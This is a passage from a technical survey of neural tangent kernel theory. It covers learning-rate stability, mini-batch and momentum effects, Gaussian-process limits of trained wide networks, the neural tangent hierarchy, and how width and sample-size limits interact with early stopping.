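Training the linearised network becomes unstable at a higher learning rate than the threshold, $2n/\lambda_{\max}$. Between the threshold and this rate, the component along the largest eigenvalue changes sign at every step and shrinks more slowly than the component along the smallest, so the overall contraction factor is no longer $1-\eta\lambda_{\min}/n$. At the threshold, both components shrink by the same factor, $(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})$.

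For the 100 inputs at 60-degree angles, the threshold is 11.5 and the limit of stability is 11.8. The two differ most, by a factor of 2, when all the eigenvalues are equal. The condition does not depend on width as long as the network is defined with the factor $1/\sqrt m$. In the more common parametrisation, where the initial weights themselves are small, Lee and colleagues obtain the same results by dividing the learning rate by the width.

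### Why the constants hide the sample size

Lee and colleagues hold the training set fixed, so their constants and the width at which their bounds begin to hold may depend on $n$ in any way. In their proof, that width is at least $(18C^3R/\lambda_{\min}^2)^2$, where $R$ bounds the initial residual and $C$ bounds the Jacobian and its Lipschitz constant. $C$, $R$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ can all change with $n$.

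The two-layer network with a smooth activation shows how strong the dependence can be. Suppose that its labels have size of order one and its initial output is zero, so $\|r_0\|$ is of order $\sqrt n$. The earlier bound on kernel drift under gradient flow is then of order $n\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}/\sqrt m$. Putting this in place of $\delta$ bounds the root-mean-square gap on the training set by a multiple of

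$$\frac{n\,\lambda_{\max}^{1/2}}{\lambda_{\min}^{3/2}\sqrt m} .$$

If $\lambda_{\max}$ grows like $n$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ stays constant, the width must grow like $n^3$ to keep this bound fixed. If $\lambda_{\min}$ falls like $1/n$, as Lai and colleagues found for a ReLU network with evenly spaced inputs on a line, the width must grow like $n^6$. Both cases are consistent with a rate of $1/\sqrt m$ at fixed $n$, so the theorem does not give the width needed for a particular dataset or cover a limit in which $m$ and $n$ grow together.

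### Other losses

A penalty that pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$ can provide contraction in place of $\lambda_{\min}$. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) adds such a penalty to general convex losses, for which the linearised network usually has no closed-form solution. The network then stays within a multiple of $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ of its linearisation, for some power $c$, at all times and for all inputs.

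The penalty makes the linearised problem strongly convex in the weights, so two solutions of the linearised flow approach each other exponentially, even along directions that the training data do not determine. Errors at new inputs therefore also shrink, but the network no longer fits the labels exactly.

### Mini-batches

Training on random batches of examples replaces $r_k$ in the recursion with $D_kr_k$. The diagonal matrix $D_k$ sets the residuals of unused examples to zero and scales up the others so that $D_k$ is the identity on average. How much this adds to the gap depends on what the network is compared with.

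If the limiting model trains on the same batches in the same order, the sampling noise enters both models and largely cancels in the difference between them. The remaining error is again a kernel error multiplied by a residual. *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) makes this comparison for training on a stream of new examples. In that setting, the network follows its kernel counterpart if its width is at least a certain power of the number of steps.

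If the reference is full-batch gradient descent, the noise does not cancel. Zhou and colleagues, sampling one example per step, bound the expected squared gap after $k$ steps by a multiple of

$$\frac{d(\eta k)^5\log^2m}m+\eta\log k ,$$

apart from a factor that depends on depth. Widening the network removes only the part with $m$ in the denominator. A rough calculation explains the rest. Each step adds noise with squared size of order $\eta^2$, and after $j$ further steps the squared size of its effect on the predictions has fallen to order $\eta/j$. Adding this up over all past steps gives $\eta\log k$.

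A smaller learning rate lowers this noise but requires more steps. In the earlier standard case, Zhou and colleagues use a learning rate of order $n^{-1/2}$ and about $n$ steps, computing one gradient per step. Full-batch training takes about $\sqrt n$ steps with $n$ gradients each, so the stochastic method computes fewer gradients by a factor of $\sqrt n$. However, the sufficient width rises from order $dn^{5/2}$ to order $dn^3$, or from 160 million neurons per layer to 5 billion in the earlier example.

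Mini-batch noise doesn't prevent convergence when the linearised network can fit every label. Let $\theta^*$ be the solution closest to $\theta_0$. A step on example $i$ changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(2-\eta K_0(x_i,x_i)\big)\,r_{k,i}^2 .$$

This is never positive if $\eta\le2/K_0(x_i,x_i)$, so a step on any example cannot move the weights farther from the solution. Averaging over examples gives exponential convergence for any fixed $\eta$ strictly below the smallest of these limits. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) states the same conclusion for mini-batches and a small enough step size. The limit on $\eta$ is stricter than for full batches. For the 100 inputs at 60-degree angles, where the limiting kernel is 1/2 on the diagonal, it is 4 instead of 11.8.

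How much the noise slows training depends on the data. *SGD with memory* (2024) analyses linearised networks whose kernel eigenvalues follow a power law. It distinguishes a signal-dominated regime, where the directions of the target that the network learns slowly determine how fast the loss falls, from a noise-dominated regime, where the accumulated sampling noise does.

### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Lee and colleagues derive the resulting dynamics for the linearised network, whose residual obeys

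$$r_{k+1}=(1+\beta)r_k-\beta r_{k-1}-\frac\eta nK_0r_k .$$

Along an eigenvector with $a=\eta\lambda/n$, the decay factors under momentum $\beta$ are the roots of $z^2-(1+\beta-a)z+\beta=0$. Momentum mainly helps slow directions. With $\beta=0.9$ and $a=0.001$, the residual eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.989 per step, compared with 0.999 without momentum, which is about eleven times as fast. With $a=0.1$, the same momentum slows the decay, changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.949. Using $\beta\approx0.47$ instead would give about 0.68.

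With momentum, each step of the finite network is a weighted sum of past gradients, so the change in outputs involves products $\bar J_kJ_i^{\top}$ with the Jacobians of steps $i\le k$. These products stay close to $K_\infty$ if the weights have barely moved. The contraction argument needs more care because the state consists of two successive residuals and the matrix that advances it is not symmetric, so an error can grow for several steps before it decays. Stability still gives a bound of the same kind, but with a larger constant. Theorem 2.1 covers only gradient descent and gradient flow without momentum.

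### Replacing steps by continuous time

If the finite network takes discrete steps and the reference is a flow, the step-size error adds to the kernel error. In the worked example, the step-size error is 0.019 after ten steps, more than twice the largest gap the kernel error can cause.

At larger learning rates, gradient descent can oscillate, while gradient flow does not. For $a=1.9$, gradient descent multiplies the component by $-0.9$ at each step, so the component changes sign every step and shrinks slowly. The flow multiplies it by 0.15 over the same time. A theorem about gradient flow therefore cannot show which learning rates are safe.

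Momentum changes the time scale as well. In the continuous-time equation that Lee and colleagues use, one step corresponds to a time of $\sqrt\eta$ instead of $\eta$, and the friction is $(1-\beta)/\sqrt\eta$. If $\eta$ tends to zero while $\beta$ stays fixed, the friction grows without bound, the inertia disappears, and the dynamics become ordinary gradient flow, sped up by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$.

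For mini-batches, Oberweis and Cayci replace the random steps with a stochastic differential equation driven by Gaussian noise. They rely on an earlier result that this is a weak approximation of order one, meaning that averages over many runs are accurate to order $\eta$ over a fixed period. This does not imply that a single run stays close to a path of the equation.

Their bound on the expected gap between the noisy network and its linearisation uses only the fact that both approach the labels until the weights leave the lazy region. The bound decays exponentially over time but does not shrink as the output scale $\alpha$ grows. In the worked example, the same reasoning would bound the gap at step 10 by $2\times0.9^{10}\approx0.70$, about 90 times the bound from the error recursion.

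## How trained networks vary from one initialisation to another

The bounds so far apply to a single network trained from one random initialisation. Two copies of a wide network trained on the same data from different random seeds both fit the training labels, but their predictions at new inputs usually differ because part of each copy's random initial output remains there. The infinite-width limit of a trained network is therefore a distribution over functions, unless the initial output is zero.

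### The limiting distribution at time t

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The initial output $f_0$ of a very wide network is approximately one, with mean zero and a covariance $C(x,x')$. Gradient flow with the limiting kernel for a time $t$ turns it into

$$G_t(x)=f_0(x)+w_t(x)^{\top}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad w_t(x)^{\top}=K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K_\infty t/n}\big).$$

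The coefficients $w_t(x)$ do not depend on the random draw, so $G_t$ is a linear function of $f_0$ plus a constant and stays Gaussian throughout training. Its mean and covariance, which Lee and colleagues derived, are

$$\mu_t(x)=w_t(x)^{\top}y,$$

$$\Sigma_t(x,x')=C(x,x')-w_t(x)^{\top}C(X,x')-C(x,X)w_t(x')+w_t(x)^{\top}C(X,X)w_t(x').$$

At a training input, the mean tends to the label and the variance tends to zero. At other inputs, the variance usually levels off above zero. With the paired initialisation, $C$ is zero, so $G_t$ is a single deterministic function.

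These formulas have the same form as those for a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from taking $f_0$ as a prior and conditioning on the labels. The posterior's coefficients are $C(x,X)C(X,X)^{-1}$, whereas a fully trained network's are $K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}$. The two agree when $K_\infty$ is proportional to $C$, which happens if training changes only the output weights. Training the hidden layer adds terms containing derivatives of the activation to the kernel, so the two generally differ.

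Suppose the ReLU network with random output signs and a trained hidden layer has one training example, with label 1. At a new input 60 degrees from that example, the trained networks' outputs have mean 0.33 and variance 0.35 across initialisations. The posterior for exact labels has mean 0.61 and variance 0.31. Its coefficients minimise the variance, so the trained networks can never vary less than this posterior.

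Stopping early breaks the correspondence even when $K_\infty=C$. Suppose training has moved the mean halfway to the labels along some eigenvector of the kernel. The variance across trained networks in that direction is then a quarter of the prior variance, whereas a posterior that allows for noisy labels and has the same mean would keep half.

### Distances between distributions

We can compare finite networks with $G_t$ by drawing many of each, recording their outputs at $x$, and pairing each network with one draw of $G_t$. The Wasserstein distance of order 2, $\mathcal W_2$, is the root-mean-square difference within pairs under the pairing that minimises it. When the output is a single number, that pairing matches the two sets of outputs in sorted order. If one distribution is the other shifted by $c$, the distance is $|c|$. The distance of order 1 uses the mean absolute difference instead.

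Any pairing of trained networks with limiting solutions gives an upper bound on the distance between their distributions, so a proof can pair each network with the solution that starts from nearly the same function. The best pairing may give a much smaller bound. For example, if the limit is a standard Gaussian and each network adds an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1, the networks typically differ from their paired solutions by about 0.1, but the two distributions are only about 0.005 apart.

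A bound on $\mathcal W_2$ must also cover rare initialisations with large errors, which a high-probability bound can exclude. Suppose one initialisation in 10,000 produces an error of 100 and all the others produce none. The error is then zero with probability 0.9999, but its mean square is 1. A bound on the mean square does imply a high-probability bound. If the mean square is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then by Markov's inequality the error exceeds $s$ with probability at most $\varepsilon^2/s^2$.

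### A bound for trained shallow networks

In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan bound this distance for two-layer networks under gradient flow. Training changes both layers, all initial weights are standard Gaussian, and the network divides $\langle w_j,x\rangle$ by $\sqrt d$ before applying the activation. The activation and its derivative must be bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes the ReLU. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive and the network is wide enough, then at each input $x$

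$$\mathcal W_2^2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)\le\nu\left(\frac{a_1\log m}{\lambda_{\min}^3\,md}+\frac{a_2\,d\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda_{\min}^{\nu}\,m^{\nu/4}}\right).$$

The exponent $\nu$ can be any fixed number that is at least 5. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the data and the activation but not explicitly on $m$, $d$ or $t$. At a fixed time, the squared distance is therefore of order $(\log m)/m$.

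The factor $1/d$ does not mean that a higher input dimension helps, because the constant $a_1$ contains the norms of the inputs, which grow with $d$ if the coordinates stay of order one. If the norms stay fixed, dividing by $\sqrt d$ makes $\lambda_{\min}$ shrink as $d$ grows.

A larger $\nu$ extends the range of times the theorem covers but introduces a higher power of $1/\lambda_{\min}$. Ignoring constants, $\nu=8$ keeps the time-dependent term below $1/m$ up to $t=m^{1/8}$, which is 5.6 for a million neurons. With $\nu=20$ the range extends to $t=\sqrt m$, or 1,000, but the factor $\lambda_{\min}^{-20}$ is $10^{20}$ if $\lambda_{\min}=0.1$. The proof also requires a slightly larger $\nu$ than the theorem states. At $\nu=5$, one estimate in the proof is of order $m^{-1/2}$, larger than the $m^{-5/4}$ in the theorem, but the exponents are consistent from $\nu=8$ onwards.

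### Good and bad initialisations

The proof bounds the distance from the network to its linearisation and the distance from the linearisation to $G_t$, then adds the two bounds.

To bound the distance between the network and its linearisation, Mosig García and colleagues divide the possible initial weights into a good set and a bad set. In the good set, the weights have a typical overall size, no single weight is larger than $\sqrt{\nu\log m}$, and $K_0$ lies within $\lambda_{\min}/2$ of $K_\infty$. The continuity argument then shows that the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$ at all times. The logarithm comes from the largest output weight, which determines how quickly the Jacobian can change.

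In the bad set the kernel's smallest eigenvalue may be zero or close to it, so nothing guarantees that the residual decays. The proof repeatedly uses the integral

$$\int_0^t e^{-\lambda s}\,ds=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is positive but equals $t$ when $\lambda=0$. Each bound on how far the weights have moved therefore contains powers of $t$, and combining them gives $t^8$ in the squared gap. The proof splits the bad set further according to how large the output weights are. The gap can be larger for larger weights, but their probability falls fast enough for the total to stay small.

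Mosig García and colleagues leave open whether $t^8$ is sharp, and suggest that it may reflect a drift into feature learning. A short argument shows that it is not sharp. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta_t\|^2$, so the squared speed integrates to at most the initial loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|^2\le t\,L(\theta_0),$$

whatever happens to the kernel. With a bounded activation, the output at any input is at most a constant times the length of the vector of output weights, so its square grows at most linearly in $t$. The same holds for the linearised network. Bad initialisations therefore contribute a factor of at most $1+t$, multiplied by a power of $m$ that their small probability can offset.

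There is another time factor that the theorem does not show. For the distance between the linearised network and $G_t$ at a new input, Proposition 3.7 gives

$$\mathcal W_2^2\big(f^{\text{lin}}_t(x),G_t(x)\big)\le\frac{C'}m(1+t^2).$$

This factor appears in the version of the paper that includes thanks to two readers for finding a problem in the proposition's proof. The proof of the main theorem absorbs the whole bound into its constants, which is valid for a fixed $t$ but not when $t$ grows with $m$. With $\nu=8$ and a million neurons, $t^2/m$ exceeds both terms in the theorem for $t$ between about 4 and 10, again ignoring constants.

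The factor of $t^2$ seems avoidable. It arises because the proof bounds the residual by its initial size at every moment and then integrates over time. For good initialisations the residual decays exponentially, so the integral is finite and the squared distance is of order $1/m$ at all times. Bad initialisations would still contribute a $t^2$ term, but one multiplied by a much smaller power of $m$.

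Whether $1/m$ is the right rate for the squared distance depends on the initialisation. With the paired initialisation the limit is deterministic, so it can be paired with the finite network in only one way, and the squared distance is the mean squared error. Random variation in $K_0$ generally makes this of order $1/m$. With independent weights the limit has its own variance, so the squared distance can leave out part of the error, as in the Gaussian example above. Mosig García and colleagues note that Trevisan obtained a squared distance of order $1/m^2$ for untrained networks, and they take this as a sign that their rate for trained networks could be improved.

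### An experiment with 10,000 networks per width

To test the rate, Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 independent sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256. Every network had the same single training point and took 100 steps at learning rate 0.1, so $t=10$. They then drew 10,000 samples from $G_t$ and computed the distance between these samples and the networks' outputs. The distance fell roughly as a power law in width.

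The finite number of samples limits how small a distance such experiments can measure. Two sets of 10,000 draws from the same distribution have a squared distance of up to about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, ignoring a constant factor. The theoretical rate $(\log m)/m$ falls to that level at a width of about 650, so the experiment stops well before sampling noise should dominate. It uses only one training time, so it does not test the powers of $t$.

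In a separate test with two training points, the same group trained 100 networks of width 700 and 100 of width 1,000 for 20,000 steps each. They plotted the outputs alongside the mean and 95 per cent band of the Gaussian process $G_t$, which approximated the networks well.

### Bounds that hold at all times

Melchor Hernandez, Girardi and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Convergence of Trained Quantum Neural Networks to a Gaussian Process*, proved a bound that holds at every training time $t$ and does not grow with $t$. Their network is a quantum circuit whose adjustable angles play the role of weights. Its width is the number of qubits, $m$, and its output is the sum of the qubits' expected measurements divided by a normalising factor. For circuits of fixed depth where each angle affects only a few qubits and the factor is $\sqrt m$, their bound on the distance is of order $m^{-1/4}\log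 m$, which shrinks more slowly than the classical $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$.

The distance is of order 1 and counts any difference larger than a chosen cap $s$ as exactly $s$. An initialisation with probability $p$ can therefore add at most $ps$ to the distance, no matter how long training lasts or how far the output drifts. The same cap would remove the $t^8$ from the classical theorem, because the expected capped gap between the network and its linearisation is at most a constant times $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$, plus $s$ times the probability of a bad initialisation.

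The assumptions also differ, since each qubit's measurement lies between $-1$ and $1$ and each angle starts uniformly distributed on $[0,\pi]$, so no initial weight is exceptionally large. As in the classical theorem, the limiting kernel must be invertible, and its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ must be large enough for the given width. For circuits of fixed depth, it must exceed a multiple of $n/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor. The normalising factor can shrink exponentially with depth, which weakens the bound. Physicists call the underlying problem a barren plateau, because the gradients almost vanish.

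Melchor Hernandez and colleagues compare the outputs at all possible inputs jointly, while the classical theorem treats one input at a time. They assume a finite number of possible inputs, and their constant grows as the $3/2$ power of that number.

Recent work on networks with random, untrained weights relaxes some of these restrictions. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives an explicit order-1 bound for deep networks at a single input, using fourth moments instead of assuming Gaussian weights. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) extends Gaussian approximation from finite sets of inputs to whole functions. It starts from a finite-set bound that, under a condition on the rank of the covariance, grows only as the square root of the number of inputs.

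### The neural tangent hierarchy

The bounds above give the largest possible size of the gap. An expansion in powers of $1/m$ estimates the gap itself, starting from how the kernel changes.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived an exact system of equations for gradient flow. Write $K^{(2)}_t$ for the tangent kernel. Its rate of change involves a kernel with three inputs, whose rate of change involves one with four, and so on:

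$$\frac{d}{dt}r_{t,i}=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^nK^{(2)}_t(x_i,x_l)\,r_{t,l},$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}K^{(2)}_t(x,x')=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^nK^{(3)}_t(x,x',x_l)\,r_{t,l},$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}K^{(3)}_t(x,x',x'')=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^nK^{(4)}_t(x,x',x'',x_l)\,r_{t,l}.$$

The three-input kernel is $K^{(3)}(x,x',x'')=\langle\nabla_\theta K^{(2)}(x,x'),\nabla_\theta f(x'')\rangle$. It measures how the kernel entry for $x$ and $x'$ changes when a gradient step raises the output at $x''$. Each later kernel is defined from the previous one in the same way.

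For deep networks with smooth activations and Gaussian weights, Huang and Yau show that the kernel with $\ell$ inputs is at most of order $m^{1-\ell/2}$, up to logarithms. This holds until $t$ approaches a power of $m$ slightly below $1/2$, and it requires any small group of training inputs to be linearly independent. The three-input kernel starts even smaller, at order $1/m$, because its output weights appear an odd number of times and cancel on average. The four-input kernel is also of order $1/m$ and adds to it over time. Hence

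$$\Big|\frac{d}{dt}K^{(2)}_t(x,x')\Big|\lesssim\frac{1+t}m,$$

again up to logarithms. This confirms the $1/m$ movement that Lee and colleagues had measured. Huang and Yau also use these estimates to show that a width of order $(n/\lambda)^3$, apart from logarithms, is enough for gradient flow to fit the labels, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. The best earlier result for such networks required the fourth power of $n$.

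### What truncation costs

The hierarchy has infinitely many equations, so a calculation has to stop somewhere. Huang and Yau keep the kernel with $p$ inputs fixed at its initial value and solve the equations below it. The root-mean-square error on the training set is then at most of order

$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}}{m^{p/2}}\min\Big\{t,\frac n\lambda\Big\}.$$

| Kernel held fixed | Error at a fixed time | Kernel values to store for 1,000 examples |
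|---|---|---|
| $K^{(2)}$, the linearised network | $m^{-1}$ | $10^6$ |
| $K^{(3)}$ | $m^{-3/2}$ | $10^9$ |
| $K^{(4)}$ | $m^{-2}$ | $10^{12}$ |

Huang and Yau's theorem takes $p$ to be even, although they also discuss $p=3$. Each additional level multiplies the error bound by $t/\sqrt m$ and the number of kernel values by $n$. With $m=10{,}000$ neurons, $n/\lambda=10$ and $t=10$, the error bound, ignoring constants, is 0.11 if $K^{(2)}$ is held fixed and 0.0011 if $K^{(4)}$ is held fixed.

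Adding levels to the hierarchy stops improving the approximation once the training time $t$ is comparable to $\sqrt m$. The theorem also requires $t$ to stay below a multiple of $\sqrt{\lambda m/n}$, up to logarithms, and convergence takes a time of order $n/\lambda$. A truncated hierarchy can therefore approximate the network to the end of training only if the width $m$ is well above $(n/\lambda)^3$. For narrower networks, it describes only the early part of training.

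### Averages over initialisations

The hierarchy starts from one network's own initial kernels, so its predictions are for that network. Predicting how networks differ across initialisations requires averaging these kernels and their products over initialisations. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, proposed a rule for how such averages scale with width.

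Their method applies to averages of products of the output and its derivatives, with the weight indices summed in pairs. Draw one point for each factor, and connect two points if their factors share a summed index. If there are $v$ points, forming $e$ connected groups of even size and $o$ groups of odd size, the average is at most of order

$$m^{\,e+o/2-v/2}.$$

For the average kernel, there are two factors in one connected pair, so the exponent is $1+0-1=0$. The initial rate of change of the average kernel involves products such as

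$$\mathbb E\big[f(x_1)\;\nabla_\theta f(x_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta^2f(x_3)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_4)\big].$$

The three derivatives share summed indices and so form one group, while $f(x_1)$ forms another by itself. Both groups have an odd number of members, which gives an exponent of $0+1-2=-1$. To check this, Dyer and Gur-Ari computed the average over 1,000 initialisations at widths from 128 to 8,192. The fitted exponents were $-0.98$, $-1.03$ and $-1.01$ for linear, ReLU and tanh networks with three hidden layers.

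The rule comes from writing the average of a product of Gaussian variables as a sum over all ways of pairing them. Each pairing forces some neuron indices to be equal, and every index that remains free contributes a factor of $m$ when summed. Dyer and Gur-Ari count the free indices with Feynman diagrams, which physicists use for similar integrals. They proved the rule for deep linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. For other deep networks it is a conjecture. The rule gives only an upper limit on the exponent. For one average involving a third derivative, the limit was $-1$, but linear and ReLU networks had exponents close to $-2$.

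The rule also indicates which terms to keep at order $1/m$. Kernels with five or more inputs contribute only at order $1/m^2$, so the leading change in the tangent kernel is

$$K_t-K_0\approx-\frac1n\sum_iK^{(3)}_0(\cdot,\cdot,x_i)\int_0^t r^{\text{lin}}_{s,i}\,ds+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,l}K^{(4)}_0(\cdot,\cdot,x_i,x_l)\int_0^t r^{\text{lin}}_{s,i}\int_0^s r^{\text{lin}}_{u,l}\,du\,ds .$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the untrained network and its linearised training, so one can compute it without training the real network. When $K_0$ is invertible, the residuals decay and the integrals converge, so the correction levels off. Putting the corrected kernel back into the equation for the residual gives the output to order $1/m$. Dyer and Gur-Ari derive this for gradient flow and also obtain the $1/m$ scaling of the average kernel change for stochastic gradient descent. They assume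 without proof that the time expansion and the large-width limit can be exchanged.

*Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagrams to networks with convolutions, skip connections and global average pooling. Bordelon and Pehlevan developed a dynamical theory that follows the fluctuations of kernels and predictions together during training and also covers mean-field scaling.

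In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) adapted the method to compute the corrections themselves, including their constants. They also proved that the diagonal entries of the kernel have no finite-width correction for ReLU and other scale-invariant activations. This result presumably applies to the average kernel, since Hanin and Nica showed that the same entries fluctuate strongly in deep, narrow networks. For general inputs, Guillen and colleagues solved the first-order equations numerically, and the results agreed with the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

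## Sending width to infinity before sample size

Most of the bounds so far keep the training set fixed while the network gets wider. To study how well a network learns from more data, we also have to let the number of samples grow, and the result can depend on whether width or sample size goes to infinity first.

### Two orders, two answers

In an iterated limit, one quantity goes to infinity first and the other afterwards. For an error $E(m,n)$ that depends on width $m$ and sample size $n$, the width-first limit is $\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{m\to\infty}E(m,n)$. In a joint limit, both grow together, and a schedule $m(n)$ sets the width for each sample size.

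Training error on noisy labels shows the difference. Suppose the labels are pure noise, independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. A linearised network with $md$ weights starts from zero output and trains to convergence. It can reproduce only those label vectors that lie in the column space of its Jacobian, which generally has dimension $\min(n,md)$. The expected mean squared error that remains on the training set is therefore

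$$\sigma^2\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{md}{n}\Big).$$

If the width goes to infinity first, this error is zero for every $n$. If $n$ goes to infinity at a fixed width, the error tends to $\sigma^2$. If both grow with the load $n/(md)$ fixed at 2, it is $\sigma^2/2$.

A real ReLU network can also move its kinks to fit the noise, but at fixed width the effect vanishes as the sample size grows. With fixed output signs, the output is linear in the weights as long as each neuron stays active on the same inputs. On $n$ inputs there are at most about $n^{md}$ patterns of which neurons are active on which inputs. The best linear fit across all these patterns lowers the mean squared error below $\sigma^2$ by at most a constant multiple of $\sigma^2(md\log n)/n$.

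The two orders of limits would agree if a single width brought the network close to its infinite-width limit for every sample size. Here the necessary width is $n/d$, which has no upper bound.

### Agreement at one input and agreement everywhere

Sending width to infinity first greatly simplifies the problem, because for each fixed training set the limiting network follows kernel gradient flow with $K_\infty$ at every training time. This leaves only the statistical question of how the kernel method's test error depends on $n$, the noise and the stopping time. The constants in the first limit can depend on $n$ in any way, so a theorem like that of Lee and colleagues seems to be enough to establish that limit.

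Convergence at each input does not guarantee that the test error converges. For each input $x$, the trained network is close to its limit for most initialisations, but the exceptions may differ from one input to the next, and the test error averages over all inputs for a single initialisation. For example, a network of width $m$ could match its limit everywhere on $[0,1]$ except on a randomly placed interval of length $1/m$, where it is off by $\sqrt m$. Any given input falls in that interval with probability about $1/m$, so the network converges in probability at every input, but its mean squared distance from the limit over $[0,1]$ is 1 at every width.

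A bound that holds at all inputs at once excludes such spikes. Write $\mathcal E(f)$ for the excess risk, $f_t$ for the network and $u_t$ for the limiting flow. If $|f_t(x)-u_t(x)|\le\varepsilon$ for every $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big|\sqrt{\mathcal E(f_t)}-\sqrt{\mathcal E(u_t)}\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

A bound on the mean square over inputs would do as well, and Zhou and colleagues use one.

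Training time raises the same difficulty. A discrepancy that appears only around $t=m$ vanishes at every fixed time as the width $m$ grows, but it still appears in every finite-width network that trains for long enough. Uniformity in time therefore matters when networks are trained to convergence, or when the stopping time depends on the network itself, for example through its error on held-out data.

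According to Lai and colleagues, most earlier work assumed this transfer of test error. In *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*, Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023) make the same point about an earlier residual-network theorem that covered the kernel only pointwise.

### Covering the input space

Lai and colleagues prove their uniform convergence theorem for two-layer ReLU networks using a grid over the input region, with up to $m$ points along each coordinate. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound show that $K_0$ is within order $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$ of $K_\infty$ at every pair of grid points. The grid has as many as $m^d$ points, but this number affects the bound only through its logarithm.

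Inputs between grid points need a continuity argument. The limiting kernel is continuous, but the random kernel jumps whenever an input crosses the boundary where a neuron switches on. Lai and colleagues count the neurons close to their boundary, as Du and colleagues did, but they do so for every input in the region at once. With high probability, only a small share of neurons are close enough for training to switch them, and moving from an input to the nearest grid point can switch only these neurons. The count therefore limits how much the kernel changes between grid points and during training.

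The theorem doesn't state a rate, but its proof shows that, for a fixed training set, the kernel error is at most of order $m^{-c}$ for any $c$ below $1/4$. The limit of $1/4$ comes from a crude estimate that allows $K_\infty$ to change in proportion to the fourth root of the distance between inputs. $K_\infty$ actually changes at most in proportion to the distance itself. Apart from lengths and inner products, it depends only on the angle between the extended vectors $(x,1)$ and $(x',1)$, and moving $x$ changes this angle by at most the distance moved. With this better estimate, the same proof works for any $c$ below $1/2$.

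Once the kernel is uniformly close to its infinite-width limit, the error recursion bounds the error in the trained function at every input and time. Lai, Yu and colleagues extend this approach to deep ReLU networks with residual connections, for inputs on the sphere. Their kernel error is of order $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\log m}$, so halving it requires about 4,000 times the width.

### When to stop

After replacing the network with its infinite-width kernel limit, Lai and colleagues studied kernel regression on an interval. The label at each input $x_i$ is $f_*(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where the target $f_*$ is a function that the kernel can represent with bounded norm. These are essentially the functions with a square-integrable slope.

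The kernel acts as an operator on functions over $[0,1]$. Its $j$-th eigenvalue is of order $1/j^2$, which determines the best stopping time. By time $t$, gradient flow has fitted the roughly $\sqrt t$ components whose eigenvalues are above about $1/t$. Each fitted component adds noise of about $\sigma^2/n$, for a total of $\sigma^2\sqrt t/n$. The unfitted part of the target adds an error of at most order $1/t$. The two errors balance when $t$ is proportional to $n^{2/3}$, and both are then of order $n^{-2/3}$. No method can achieve a better power of $n$ over this whole class of targets. Lai and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network stopped at this time attains this rate.

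Training to convergence gives a much worse result. For equally spaced inputs, after a time of order $n^2\log n$, the network is within order $\sqrt{\log n}/n^2$ of the broken line that joins neighbouring labels. A fraction $s$ of the way from one input to the next, the line weights the two labels' noise by $1-s$ and $s$. The average of $(1-s)^2+s^2$ over $s$ is $2/3$, so the expected excess risk is at least $2\sigma^2/3$, however many samples there are. Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\sigma^2/3$ that holds with probability $1-O(1/n)$. For 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, the good stopping time is about 100, and these lower bounds apply from about seven million.

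Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, found the same obstacle for classifiers with one-dimensional inputs. A rule that fits every noisy label and does not behave too erratically between neighbouring points cannot reach the best possible test error. Their result does not rule out that networks in higher dimensions can fit every noisy label and still predict well.

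In practice, networks that appear to fit their training labels perfectly often predict well. Lai and colleagues suggest that many such experiments stop early unintentionally, because a classifier can reach 100 per cent training accuracy long before its loss approaches zero. They trained networks of width 10,000 on 100 points in three dimensions with eight classes, after replacing each label with a random one with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. With clean labels, the networks reached perfect accuracy at almost the best time to stop training. The gap between these two times widened as the labels became noisier. AlexNet, a convolutional network, showed the same pattern on the CIFAR-10 images. These results support their explanation for classification, but they don't show how well networks in high dimensions predict when the loss really reaches zero.

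### From an iterated limit to a width schedule

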